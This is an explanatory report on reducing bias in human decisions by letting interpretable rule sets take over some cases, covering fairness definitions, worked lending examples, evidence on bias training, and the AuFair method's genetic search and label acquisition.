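# Reducing bias in human decisions by letting an interpretable model take over some of them

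## What does it mean for a model to take over some of a person's decisions?

Judges setting bail, loan officers approving credit and recruiters choosing whom to interview may treat one group of people worse than another. One proposed remedy is partial takeover, in which a model decides a defined subset of the cases and the person decides the rest. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, designed a version meant to reduce bias. Its model is a rule set, a short list of if-then conditions that a person can read and check. The hope is that the person and the model together will decide more fairly than the person does alone, without making many more mistakes.

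Splitting cases between people and an algorithm can make sense even when fairness is not a concern. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) objected that debates about automation compare the average performance of people and algorithms, as if an organisation had to automate every case or none. They tested a split on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%. This worked because the algorithm's mistakes were concentrated in some of the images (it made none on about 40% of them), and doctors who no longer had to read the easy images could pool several opinions on the hard ones.

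Accuracy was the only aim there. Adding fairness as a second aim requires defining it, which takes some notation. Let x be a case, meaning the recorded facts about one applicant or defendant, and let h be the decision-maker. Then h(x) is the person's decision, which is 1 if favourable, such as granting a loan or release before trial, and 0 if unfavourable. Each case also has a true label, y, which is the correct decision. For a loan, y is 1 if the applicant would repay. Applicants with y = 1 are called qualified, or deserving, whatever the person decided. The variable z marks membership of a protected group, defined by sex, race or another characteristic that should not affect the decision.

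Past decisions are usually recorded, but true labels are much harder to get. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court does not learn whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A panel of experts can sometimes supply the missing labels, but this costs money.

### What counts as fair

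Write f(x) for the final decision on a case, whoever made it. Three definitions of fairness come up again and again:

- Demographic parity: both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate, so that Pr(f = 1 | z = 0) = Pr(f = 1 | z = 1).
- Equalized odds: the two rates match among people with the same true label, so that Pr(f = 1 | z = 0, y) = Pr(f = 1 | z = 1, y), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
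- Equal opportunity: the same condition, but only for y = 1. Deserving people have the same chance of the favourable decision in both groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also rule out perfect decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, which violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points but satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity, as perfect decisions always do.

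So, unfortunately, does a lender who approves everybody. Constant decisions meet all three definitions, which is why any sensible method tracks errors alongside fairness.

From here on, this report mostly uses the true positive rate gap, which is the absolute difference between Pr(f = 1 | z = 0, y = 1) and Pr(f = 1 | z = 1, y = 1). It is zero exactly when equal opportunity holds. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky measured bias this way, although their method can also use demographic parity or equalized odds. The gap shows how much more often deserving people are turned away in one group than in the other, and most complaints of discrimination are about deserving people being turned away. Equal opportunity also requires less than equalized odds, so it typically leaves more room for accuracy, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out.

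Comparing people with the same true label can considerably change the estimate of bias. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that New York City judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning those equally likely to miss court or face a new arrest if released, the paper estimated a gap of 4.2 points on its most conservative estimate. This figure averages over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, so it is closely related to the true positive rate gap but not identical to it. By that estimate, someone trying to correct the full raw gap would include 2.6 points that did not come from judges treating similar defendants differently.

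The New York study also warns that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can raise the measured misconduct of Black defendants, and so affect the true label. A gap of zero would show that judges treat defendants with equal labels equally, but the labels could still reflect earlier discrimination.

### Who decides first, and who decides last

A model can share work with a person in several ways, which affect the gap differently. The table shows three.

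| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who makes the final decision | Does the person see the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial takeover | The model, if a rule covers the case | The model on covered cases, the person on all others | Only if no rule covers it |
| Deferral | The model, which decides or passes | The model, unless it passes the case on | Only if the model passes it |
| Advice | The model, with a recommendation | The person, always | Yes |

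In the familiar arrangement, a model gives advice and a person decides. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) gives the example of an investor who receives a model's suggestion, weighs it against her own understanding of the situation and then chooses. A model can also advise on only some cases. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes TeamRules, a system that recommends a decision only when one of its rules covers the case and the person seems likely to accept the recommendation. The person still makes the final decision, so a biased person can reject advice that would have helped.

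Deferral closely resembles partial takeover. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a version called learning to defer, in which a model either predicts or outputs "pass", and the person decides only the passed cases. The system's output is (1 − s) × (the model's prediction) + s × (the person's decision), where s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it does not. The same expression describes partial takeover, with s equal to 0 wherever a rule covers the case. The two are therefore indistinguishable on any single case, since either the model or the person decides it. But under deferral the model decides unless there is a reason to involve the person, whereas under partial takeover the person decides unless a specific, readable rule applies.

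When the model is in use, its rules come first, and a new case reaches the person only if no rule covers it. The model therefore doesn't override the person, who has made no decision on the cases it handles. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky write of "replacing" the person's decisions, which is accurate for the historical records their method learns from, where the rules change answers the person has already given.

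Sport has the clearest examples of a true override. Since 2026 Major League Baseball has let players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, and a camera system then gives a binding ruling. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 8,447 challenges between opening day and late August, of which 4,525 (53.6%) overturned the umpire's call. The umpire still judges every pitch the batter does not swing at, and the camera system corrects only the mistakes that players challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

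*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) describes another drawback of reversing decisions after the fact, using professional tennis as an example. When an official wrongly calls a ball out, the rally stops. The Hawk-Eye camera system can correct the call, but the players cannot resume the rally, so the chair umpire must award the point or order a replay. Bail decisions have a similar problem with higher stakes, because a reversal cannot undo a week that the defendant has already spent in jail. A rule that decides the case from the start avoids having to reverse a person's decision, but it also removes that person's chance to notice something missing from the file.

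Actual systems mix these forms. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that checks visitors' applications to extend their stay. If-then rules, some written by officers and some derived by machine learning from past files, approve the eligibility of routine applicants. Officers assess everyone else's eligibility, and the tool never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. This is partial takeover of one step, combined with a form in which the person can override the model, because an officer then reviews every file for security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and may overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. The takeover goes further in a few programmes. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, rules written by officers give final approval to some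 electronic travel authorizations.

### A worked example

To see how a takeover changes the gap, suppose a lender's applicants include 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women. The loan officer approves 80 of these men and 60 of these women, so the true positive rate gap is 20 percentage points. The lender then adopts a single rule that approves everyone it covers. The rule covers no men. It covers 30 of the qualified women, 12 of whom the officer had approved, and 10 unqualified women, 2 of whom the officer had approved.

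| Applicants | Number | Approved by the officer alone | Approved after the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Qualified women, covered | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Qualified women, not covered | 70 | 48 | 48 |
| Unqualified women, covered | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The officer and the rule together approve 78 qualified women, and the gap falls from 20 points to 2. The takeover prevents 18 mistakes by approving qualified women whom the officer would have refused. It adds 8 mistakes by approving unqualified women whom the officer would have correctly refused. The lender makes 10 fewer mistakes overall, but is worse off if a bad loan costs more than two and a quarter times as much as a missed good one.

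Those 8 new mistakes don't affect the true positive rate gap, which depends only on qualified applicants. Equalized odds would count the mistakes. If 100 unqualified women had applied in all, their approval rate would have risen by 8 percentage points.

The general formula is short. Take one group's deserving members. Let c be the share of them that the rules cover, m the rules' approval rate on those covered people, and p the person's approval rate on the same people. Then

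change in the group's true positive rate = c × (m − p).

This follows from splitting the group's rate into a covered part and an uncovered part. The takeover changes the covered part from c × p to c × m. The uncovered part stays the same as long as the person keeps deciding those cases as before, so the group's rate changes by c × (m − p). In the example, c is 0.30, m is 1 and p is 12 out of 30, or 0.40, so the change is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

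The result therefore depends heavily on which people the rule covers. The officer approved 60% of qualified women overall but only 40% of those the rule covers. If the rule had instead covered 30 women whom the officer approved at the overall rate, p would have been 0.60, the women's approval rate would have risen by 12 points, and a gap of 8 points would have remained.

The gap changes by the difference between the two groups' changes in approval rate, so it can widen even when every changed decision is correct and accuracy improves. Suppose the rule also covers 20 qualified men, of whom the officer had approved 14. The men's rate rises by 0.20 × (1 − 0.70), or 6 points, to 86%. More qualified people now get loans than under the original rule, but the gap is 8 points instead of 2.

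A rule can also close the gap by refusing qualified men. Suppose a rule covers 20 qualified men, all of whom the officer would have approved, and refuses every one. Here m is 0 and p is 1, so the men's rate falls by 20 points to 60% and the gap vanishes. No woman is better off, and the lender has made 20 new mistakes. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and attributes it to measuring fairness solely as a disparity between groups. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky also count errors, which penalises such a rule but does not exclude it. The rule still achieves a smaller gap than the rule that helped 18 women.

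The gap has to be measured on the combined decisions, because a rule can't be judged on its own. The original rule approves women and never applies to a man, which sounds like favouritism, but together with this officer it produces nearly equal rates. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed that, in general, components that look unfair can combine into a fair system, and components that are each fair can combine into an unfair one.

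The formula also suggests that the Canadian tool should leave any gap in the officers' decisions roughly unchanged, however many applications it handles. The tool's designers built it for speed, and it takes the applications that an officer would very likely have approved anyway, for which m and p are both close to 1. To reduce bias, a model has to identify the deserving applicants whom the person tends to refuse.

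## Why can a biased person not be corrected the way a biased model is?

Nobody would need to search for those applicants if the person's bias could be removed at its source. Engineers do have three kinds of methods for correcting biased models. Pre-processing changes the data a model learns from, as Kamiran and Calders (2011) proposed in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. In-processing changes the training, for instance by penalising unfair predictions as well as wrong ones. Post-processing changes the model's outputs without changing the model itself.

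Pre-processing and in-processing require retraining the model, and a bank cannot retrain a loan officer in the same way. The officer's habits come from years of cases, colleagues and life outside work, which the bank cannot edit, and the officer has no written objective to which the bank could add a penalty for unfairness. Post-processing needs no retraining because it starts from decisions already made, but many versions rely on information that people don't provide. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky concluded that a correction for people has to work without changing how they decide or questioning them on demand, accept yes-or-no decisions, need few true labels and be readable by the experts who must approve it.

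### Can training or better procedures change the person?

The claim that nobody can change how a person makes decisions is worth testing, because there would be little reason to hand any cases to a model if an afternoon of training removed the bias.

Many studies have tested training, and the results are mostly discouraging. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments, which on average reduced prejudice by 0.36 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone who rates their warmth towards Black people at 40 out of 100 to about 48. But the average was 0.61 in the fifth of experiments with the smallest treatment groups and only 0.19 in the fifth with the largest. This pattern suggests that small studies were published mainly when they found big effects, and extrapolating it to a very large study gives an effect of roughly zero. Only 7%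 of the outcomes measured any kind of behaviour. The review found only six experiments on diversity training, and the two largest had an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations.

One of those two took place at a large global organisation. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, randomly assigned 3,016 employees to an hour of training either on bias or on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. Employees who took the bias training expressed more support for women when it ended. The organisation then emailed everyone three requests with no visible link to the training: to pick colleagues to mentor, to nominate someone for recognition and, 14 weeks after recruitment for the trial closed, to talk to a new hire. The training did not significantly change how employees as a whole treated women in any of the three. Some groups did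 respond, such as women in the United States, who picked more women for mentoring meetings, but they had been among the most supportive of women to begin with.

Implicit bias training has had weak results in hospitals and police forces too. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers*, a systematic review, found only seven randomised trials, three of which detected a significant change in attitudes or behaviour. No study in the review measured what happened to patients. In New York City, police officers learned about implicit bias in training but later forgot some of it. *Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities for Managing Potentially Volatile Police–Public Interactions* reports that 42% of officers surveyed said they had not applied the training at all in the past month.

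*Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes a trial with 91 students in which those who received bias training scored lower on the Implicit Association Test, which infers bias from reaction times. The effect lasted the full eight weeks of the study. But scores on that test are poor predictors of what people do, as Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025) point out in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*.

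The best evidence that training can change real decisions comes from hiring. *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a seven-minute video that a telecommunications company sent to managers just before they chose whom to interview. The trial covered 3,385 managers and 10,433 job requisitions. Compared with managers who received nothing, those sent the video were 3.0 percentage points more likely to shortlist a woman and 2.1 points more likely to hire someone from another country. The increase in hiring women was not statistically significant.

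It is less clear whether the video made decisions fairer in the sense used here. In it, executives asked managers to bring in people from underrepresented backgrounds, and Arslan and colleagues accept that managers may simply have complied. The trial also counted who was hired but not how many deserving candidates from each group were rejected, so the gap in true positive rates could have widened or narrowed. A police trial has a similar limitation. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* reports that officers who had practised treating people fairly and respectfully made over 60% fewer arrests than the comparison officers, but a fall in total arrests can leave the gap between groups as wide as before.

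Changing the procedure works better than changing the person. Merla and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of attempts to reduce unconscious bias in professional decisions, many of them simulated. Of the 18 studies that changed the procedure or the information presented, 14 found a clear reduction in bias across the whole sample. Only 7 of the 18 studies that tried to change the decision-maker found one. Racial gaps in teachers' marks disappeared when they used a detailed rubric. Male recruiters showed a gender preference except when they had to set the weight of each criterion before reading the applications. In one hospital study, a standard protocol for managing labour reduced caesareans among Black patients and improved their newborns' health, without harming anyone else.

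Feedback had mixed results in the same review. Corrective feedback, combined with discussion and role-play, improved ratings of Arab and Moroccan job applicants, but the improvement faded within three months. A police course of about 12 hours, with simulator practice and immediate feedback, had better results, and complaints of discrimination fell over roughly ten months of monitoring.

These results warrant caution because only six of the 38 studies followed up with participants, and only the labour protocol and the police course had strong effects in real professional settings. Some procedural changes also steer choices without making them more accurate. For example, people chose more minority candidates when researchers grouped the majority candidates together and listed minority candidates one by one, but fewer when researchers grouped the minority candidates instead.

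Wang and Saar-Tsechansky's first constraint is too strong. An organisation can change how its people decide, and where a rubric or protocol suits the decision, it is a serious alternative to handing decisions to a model, because it costs little and a person still looks at every case. But the organisation cannot change an officer's decisions by a chosen amount, test the changed officer on last year's files, or rely on the change to last. With a model, it can routinely make and test such changes, and they last until someone retrains the model.

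### What a person cannot supply

If the person's habits stay as they are, the remaining option is to correct the decisions. Here the other constraints matter.

A credit model usually produces a number for each applicant, such as a 55% chance of repaying, while a loan officer approves or refuses. The officer may have found one refusal easy and another very hard, but both look the same in the bank's records.

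Engineers can also run a model on any case they like, including invented ones. To find out whether sex affects its decisions, they can change the recorded sex in a thousand files and run the model again. A judge has no time to decide a thousand extra cases and might not treat an imaginary defendant like a real one. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2017) describes a partial substitute called situation testing, in which two applicants with similar qualifications but from different groups apply for the same thing. A difference in outcome is evidence of discrimination, but a bank cannot use a handful of such pairs to work out which of a loan officer's thousands of decisions to change.

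Obtaining true labels is a problem for models too, though usually a smaller one, because engineers tend to choose tasks for which labels exist. For high-stakes human decisions, the label budget (the number of cases whose true label an organisation has the resources to obtain) may cover only a small part of the records.

Finally, people have to be able to check the correction, because experts will want to know why a model will decide cases they used to decide, and applicants it rejects will want a reason. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky consider this the most important requirement and say that no earlier method of output correction met it.

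### Two corrections that need scores

Reject-option classification rests on the plausible idea that bias changes only borderline decisions. If a decision-maker judges each applicant on merit and then adds a little for one group or subtracts a little for another, very strong and very weak applicants still get the same answer they would have got without the bias.

Kamiran and colleagues therefore train a model on past decisions and relabel the cases where its prediction is uncertain. Let p be the model's probability that a case deserves the favourable decision. They choose a threshold θ between 0.5 and 1 and treat a case as borderline if p is between 1 − θ and θ, inclusive. With θ = 0.6, that means any p from 0.4 to 0.6. Borderline members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision, and borderline members of the other group get the unfavourable one. A higher θ reduces the difference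 in approval rates more, but usually also lowers accuracy more.

A yes-or-no decision has no p, so it doesn't show which cases were borderline. A second version of Kamiran and colleagues' method treats a case as borderline when several models disagree about it, which they compare to an admissions committee. That could work for a real committee whose members vote separately, but most loan applications go to one officer. The bank could instead train a model to predict the officer's decisions and use its probabilities. But this would identify cases in which the officer is hard to predict, and the officer may have been quite sure about them because of private information (facts that are not in the data).

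Multiaccuracy also starts from scores, but it looks for errors anywhere. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, require a model's scores to be unbiased in every subgroup that a simple learning algorithm can identify. Formally, for every test function g in a chosen class, the average of

g(x) × (score − y)

must be no larger than a small number α. If g is 1 for divorced women and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits how much the model overrates divorced women. Setting g to −1 for them limits how much it underrates them.

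The method needs a fairly small sample with true labels. An auditing algorithm searches the sample for a pattern in the errors, and the method scales the scores down where they were too high and up where they were too low. It repeats this until the auditor finds no pattern larger than α. Kim and colleagues tried it on photographs of faces, income data and a partly simulated medical task. Accuracy improved for the groups on which the original models had performed badly, even though the method was not given data on who belonged to them.

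Multiplying scores by a factor does not correct a person's refusals. If a refusal counts as a score of 0, it stays 0 whatever the factor, so a qualified woman whom the officer refused is still refused. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky also object that the biased decision-maker must take part in the training. That seems a smaller obstacle, because recorded decisions on the labelled cases could replace new ones.

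### Flipping decisions at random

The method of Hardt and colleagues comes closest to what is needed. It works with yes-or-no decisions, without querying the decision-maker. It reverses each decision with a probability that depends only on the decision and the applicant's group.

For each group, let k be the probability of keeping an approval and r the probability of turning a refusal into an approval. If the person's true positive rate for the group is t, the new rate is

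k × t + r × (1 − t).

The same formula gives the new approval rate among undeserving people, with their old approval rate in place of t. With two groups there are four probabilities, and the method chooses them to minimise the expected loss from mistakes while making the two groups' true positive rates equal. This is a small linear program.

The loan officer in the earlier example approves 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women. Suppose the officer also approves 20 of 100 unqualified men and 20 of 100 unqualified women. The lender can close the gap by refusing a quarter of the approved men, which lowers the approval rate for qualified men to 0.75 × 80% = 60%. Or it can approve half of the refused women, which raises the rate for qualified women to 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%. Because the lender does not know who is qualified, both methods also reverse decisions on unqualified applicants.

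| | Officer alone | A quarter of approved men refused | Half of refused women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men approved | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Qualified women approved | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Unqualified men approved | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Unqualified women approved | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions out of 400 | 100 | 115 | 120 |

Both corrections reduce the gap from 20 points to zero but add mistakes, because the officer, though biased, is right more often than not. Of the 100 men the officer approved, 80 were qualified, so refusing 25 of them at random creates 20 mistakes and removes 5. Of the 120 women the officer refused, 80 were unqualified, so approving 60 of them at random creates 40 mistakes and removes 20.

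If all mistakes cost the same, the method closes this gap by refusing the men rather than approving the women, because it minimises costs. Approving the women would be cheaper only if turning away a good borrower cost at least an eighth more than making a bad loan. For most lenders the bad loan costs more, so the method would refuse the men in their case too.

The effects on individuals are hard to defend in either case. Refusing the 25 men denies loans to 20 who would have repaid. Two men with identical files can get different answers because men, and only men, are refused at random. Approving the women gives loans to 20 who deserved them and 40 who will struggle to repay, while another 20 qualified women are still refused by chance.

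The problem is even clearer with equalized odds, which also covers unqualified applicants. In this example, the solution with the fewest mistakes is to refuse about 27% of the men the officer approved and approve about 7% of the men the officer refused. This leaves the officer's decisions about women unchanged and makes decisions about men just as inaccurate, with 120 mistakes in all.

Scores would make the correction much less crude. Hardt and colleagues applied a separate cut-off for each racial group to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. This way, equal opportunity requires no lottery and changes only the decisions on people near the cut-off. If a bad loan costs about four and a half times as much as a missed good one, as they assumed, a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Even so,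 they recommended correcting outputs only when an organisation can no longer improve its predictions with better data.

The need for true labels is a further difficulty. The method uses only a few rates for each group, which can be estimated from a random sample, so Wang and Saar-Tsechansky overstate the requirement when they say it needs the true label of every past case. But the estimates may be poor. Suppose the lender pays for 400 true labels, 200 for each group, and half of the people turn out to be qualified. An estimated gap of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction. Probabilities chosen to close a 20-point gap could leave much of the real gap in place or open a new one that favours women.

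The complaint that earlier methods are not interpretable also applies only partly to this one. Its four probabilities are easier to read than almost any model, but they contain no reason for any particular decision beyond the applicant's sex and chance.

The method's underlying weakness is that it ignores income, employment, past repayments and everything else in the file, so it cannot separate the 40 refused women who would repay from the 80 who would not. Choosing among them at random approves two unqualified women for every qualified one, whereas the single rule in the earlier example approved 8 unqualified women and 18 qualified ones. Those figures were invented, and a real rule might do worse. But a correction that uses the file might find the women who would repay, if a limited number of true labels is enough to learn to identify them.

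## How does the method choose which decisions to take over?

Augmented Fairness, or AuFair, searches past files for patterns that might identify those women. The form of its rules comes from earlier work unrelated to fairness or people.

### Rules that stand in for a black box

The most accurate prediction models are often black boxes, too complicated for anyone to understand how they reach their predictions. Wang argued in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2019) that a black box can be the best model overall and still be unnecessary for many cases, much as a hospital doesn't need its most experienced doctors for a patient with textbook symptoms. In Wang's hybrid rule sets, a few rules decide the cases where they do about as well as the black box, and the black box decides the rest.

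The share of decisions that rules can take over varies widely. On survey data about young people exposed to violence, a single rule with three conditions decided 78% of the cases, and the rule and the black box together were as accurate as the black box alone. In predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital, rules could take over only 10% to 26% of cases without loss of accuracy, depending on the black box.

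To find the rules, Wang minimised a single score:

error rate + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × (coverage).

Coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide, θ₁ is the penalty for each rule and θ₂ is the reward for coverage. With θ₁ = 0.01 and θ₂ = 0.1, an extra rule improves the score if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point, or if it adds more than ten points of coverage without changing the error rate. The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. It keeps changes that improve the score and, especially early on, some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent rule set. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) penalized each condition instead of each rule, so longer rules had larger penalties. They also built a version without rules, which calculates a weighted score for each case, decides the cases with high or low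 scores and leaves the rest to the black box.

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky kept the rules but replaced the black box with a person, for nearly the opposite purpose. A hybrid rule set makes more decisions readable by taking over cases that the black box was already getting right. Rules that did the same with a person would, like the Canadian tool, leave the person's bias roughly unchanged, so AuFair does not reward coverage. It also has much less to learn from, because it starts with no true labels and has to acquire them within the label budget, while both earlier methods use the true label of every training case.

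### Two aims and no single winner

An AuFair model has positive rules, which give the favourable decision, and negative rules, which give the unfavourable one. It decides a case x in this order:

1. If x meets any positive rule, f(x) = 1.
2. Otherwise, if x meets any negative rule, f(x) = 0.
3. Otherwise the person decides, and f(x) = h(x).

The order matters when a case meets rules of both kinds. Such an applicant gets the loan, because the positive rules come first.

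AuFair judges a rule set by two numbers. Let Q be the set of past cases whose true labels it has bought so far. Then

error = the number of cases in Q for which f(x) ≠ y,

bias = the true positive rate gap, estimated from Q.

Both numbers describe the combined decisions of the rules and the person, and AuFair is designed to make both small. Dividing the error by the size of Q gives an error rate, which is easier to compare. All mistakes count the same by default, but Wang and Saar-Tsechansky let users substitute their own measures. A lender, for example, could count one bad loan as much as several missed good ones.

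When the aim is to reduce both error and bias, there is usually no single best rule set, but some are clearly worse than others. One rule set dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. Three candidates, A, B and C, illustrate this. A is the original decision-maker working alone, and B adds three rules. The figures for A and B come from an example in Wang and Saar-Tsechansky's work, while C is invented.

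| Candidate | Error rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.10 |

B dominates C because it makes fewer mistakes and has a smaller gap. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A makes fewer mistakes but B has a smaller gap. A does not dominate C, so C is excluded only because the search found B. The candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto frontier.

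Dominance does not depend on how large a difference is. A rule set with an error rate of 0.30 and a bias of 0.039 would also be on the frontier, although hardly anyone would accept 13 more mistakes in every 100 decisions to reduce the bias by a tenth of a percentage point.

If Wang and Saar-Tsechansky had used a weighted sum of the two numbers, as Wang did in the earlier work, and varied the weight to get different compromises, they could have missed good ones that are not the best choice under any weight. Suppose the search had missed B and found a candidate D, with an error rate of 0.19 and a bias of 0.02. Nothing would dominate C. But with a score of error + w × bias, C beats A only if w is above 0.25 and beats D only if w is below 0.125, so no weight selects C.

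Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, studied the same problem for models that trade accuracy against coverage. They constructed a data set of just seven cases in which a weighted sum misses one of the best compromises, and a family of data sets in which the loss approaches 25 percentage points. On real data, they found differences of less than 0.3 points on their overall score. Keeping the aims separate is therefore safer, but it may not change much in practice.

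### Where the candidate rules come from

Before the search begins, AuFair builds a list of candidate rules using FPGrowth, a standard algorithm for finding conditions that often occur together. Each rule may have at most three conditions and must apply to at least 5% of the records, or 500 people if the lender has 10,000 past applicants. This minimum keeps out rules that fit a handful of people by chance, but it also makes small groups hard to help. If women are a tenth of the applicants, any rule that applies only to women must cover at least half of them.

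AuFair keeps separate lists of positive and negative candidate rules and is designed to make both precise, so that most people covered by a positive rule really are positive. But the meaning of "positive" is seriously ambiguous here, because the method has not yet acquired any true labels and the data contain only the officer's own decisions. Taken literally, a positive candidate is a rule covering people whom the officer usually approved.

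That would exclude the most useful rules. The rule in the earlier example covered 40 women, 30 of them qualified, so its precision was 75%. But the officer had approved only 14 of the 40. Measured against the officer's decisions, the rule's precision was 35%, and the search would probably never have considered it. The search might include a pattern covering people the officer approved 80% of the time, and a rule based on it could still help the other 20%. But it would miss the rules that could help people the officer nearly always refuses.

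Wang and Saar-Tsechansky's description of their experiments includes true labels in the training data, so they may have mined the rules from those labels. In that case the rules would be better, but the tests with small label budgets would have relied on information that a real bank could not get. It would be safer to look for common patterns without using anyone's decisions, try each pattern as both a positive and a negative rule, and use the purchased labels to determine which version works. The search would then have many more candidates to evaluate.

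### How the search works

Even a short list of candidate rules allows too many combinations to try them all. For example, 200 rules can form 1,313,400 different sets of three, and AuFair isn't limited to three. It therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions, combines the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. The algorithm is based on NSGA-II, a method for problems with several aims that Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) presented in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*.

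The search starts with N rule sets, each made by drawing between one and five rules at random from each list. These produce N offspring. Every round then goes as follows:

1. Pool the N current rule sets with their N offspring.
2. Sort the pool by dominance.
3. In some rounds, buy a batch of true labels.
4. Keep the best N rule sets.
5. Produce N new offspring from them.

The sorting in step 2 divides the pool into fronts. The first front contains every rule set that no other rule set in the pool dominates. Removing those and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on. Among A, B and C, the first front is A and B, and the second is C. AuFair keeps the fronts in order until one no longer fits into the N places.

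Dominance cannot rank rule sets within that front, so NSGA-II chooses among them by crowding distance, which measures how far a rule set is from its neighbours. For each aim, the algorithm sorts the front's rule sets from lowest to highest and calculates the distance between each one's two neighbours as a share of the full range. It then adds up the distances for all the aims. The rule sets at the two ends get an infinite distance, as *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) explains, so they always rank first.

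Suppose a front consists of A, B, D and a new candidate E, with an error rate of 0.175 and a bias of 0.035, but there is room for only three. A and D stay because they are the ends of the front. B's neighbours, A and E, are 0.015 apart in error, which is half the range of 0.03, and 0.145 apart in bias, which is 91% of the range of 0.16. These add up to a crowding distance of 1.41 for B. The same calculation for E, whose neighbours are B and D, gives 0.79. The method drops E because it has the smaller distance and B already offers nearly the same compromise. This gives the user a more varied set of options.

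To produce an offspring, the algorithm draws two rule sets at random and makes the better one a parent, then repeats this for the second parent. Each rule of each parent has a 50% chance of passing to the offspring. A rule that passes then has a 90% chance of surviving mutation. Finally, the algorithm adds rules drawn at random from the candidates, at least one and at most the parents' average number of rules.

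With these numbers, the search often breaks up good combinations of rules. An offspring has a 45% chance of inheriting any given rule from a parent that has it, so if a parent has three rules that work well together, the offspring inherits all three from that parent only about 9% of the time. The harm is limited because parents compete with their offspring for places in the next round, so a good rule set can survive unchanged.

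A bigger concern is that rule sets tend to grow. If two parents have six rules each and none in common, their offspring inherits 5.4 rules on average and gains 3.5 new ones, for a total of 8.9. Nothing counters this growth unless the extra rules increase the error or the bias, because AuFair dropped Wang's penalty on each rule. Each rule is short, but the method doesn't ensure that there are few. Setting a maximum, or making a small number of rules a third aim, would help keep the list short enough for people to check.

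The search also never tests the option of using no rules, because every starting rule set has some and every offspring gets at least one new rule. So the bank has to add the unassisted loan officer to the comparison, in case the officer alone dominates everything the search found.

### Which true labels to buy

Active learning means choosing which cases to label instead of taking them at random. AuFair uses a form of query by committee, which trains several models and selects the cases they disagree on for labeling. Melville and Mooney's *Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning* describes query by bagging as a practical way to build such a committee. Bagging makes several versions of a data set by drawing cases from it at random with replacement, so some cases appear more than once in a version and others not at all.

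AuFair draws ten of these bootstrap samples. In each sample, it calculates the share of positives among the people covered by each rule in the first front's rule sets. If the share is 80%, everyone covered by the rule gets a probability of 0.8. Each person receives ten probabilities, and their variance is the person's uncertainty score. AuFair then draws a random batch of b unlabelled cases, giving those with higher scores a higher chance of selection.

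The score is useful because it directs money to rules about which there is little evidence. Suppose 80% of the people covered by a rule are positive. If this share comes from 10 cases, it will typically vary by about 13 percentage points from sample to sample, but if it comes from 1,000 cases, it will vary by little more than 1 point. Once there are enough cases to show that a rule is right only half the time, the score stops directing money to it.

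Wang and Saar-Tsechansky don't explain what "positive" means in this calculation before there are any true labels, or how to score people whom no rule covers. The second omission matters because the gap depends on those people too, and the human decision-maker still decides their cases, which are part of the final result.

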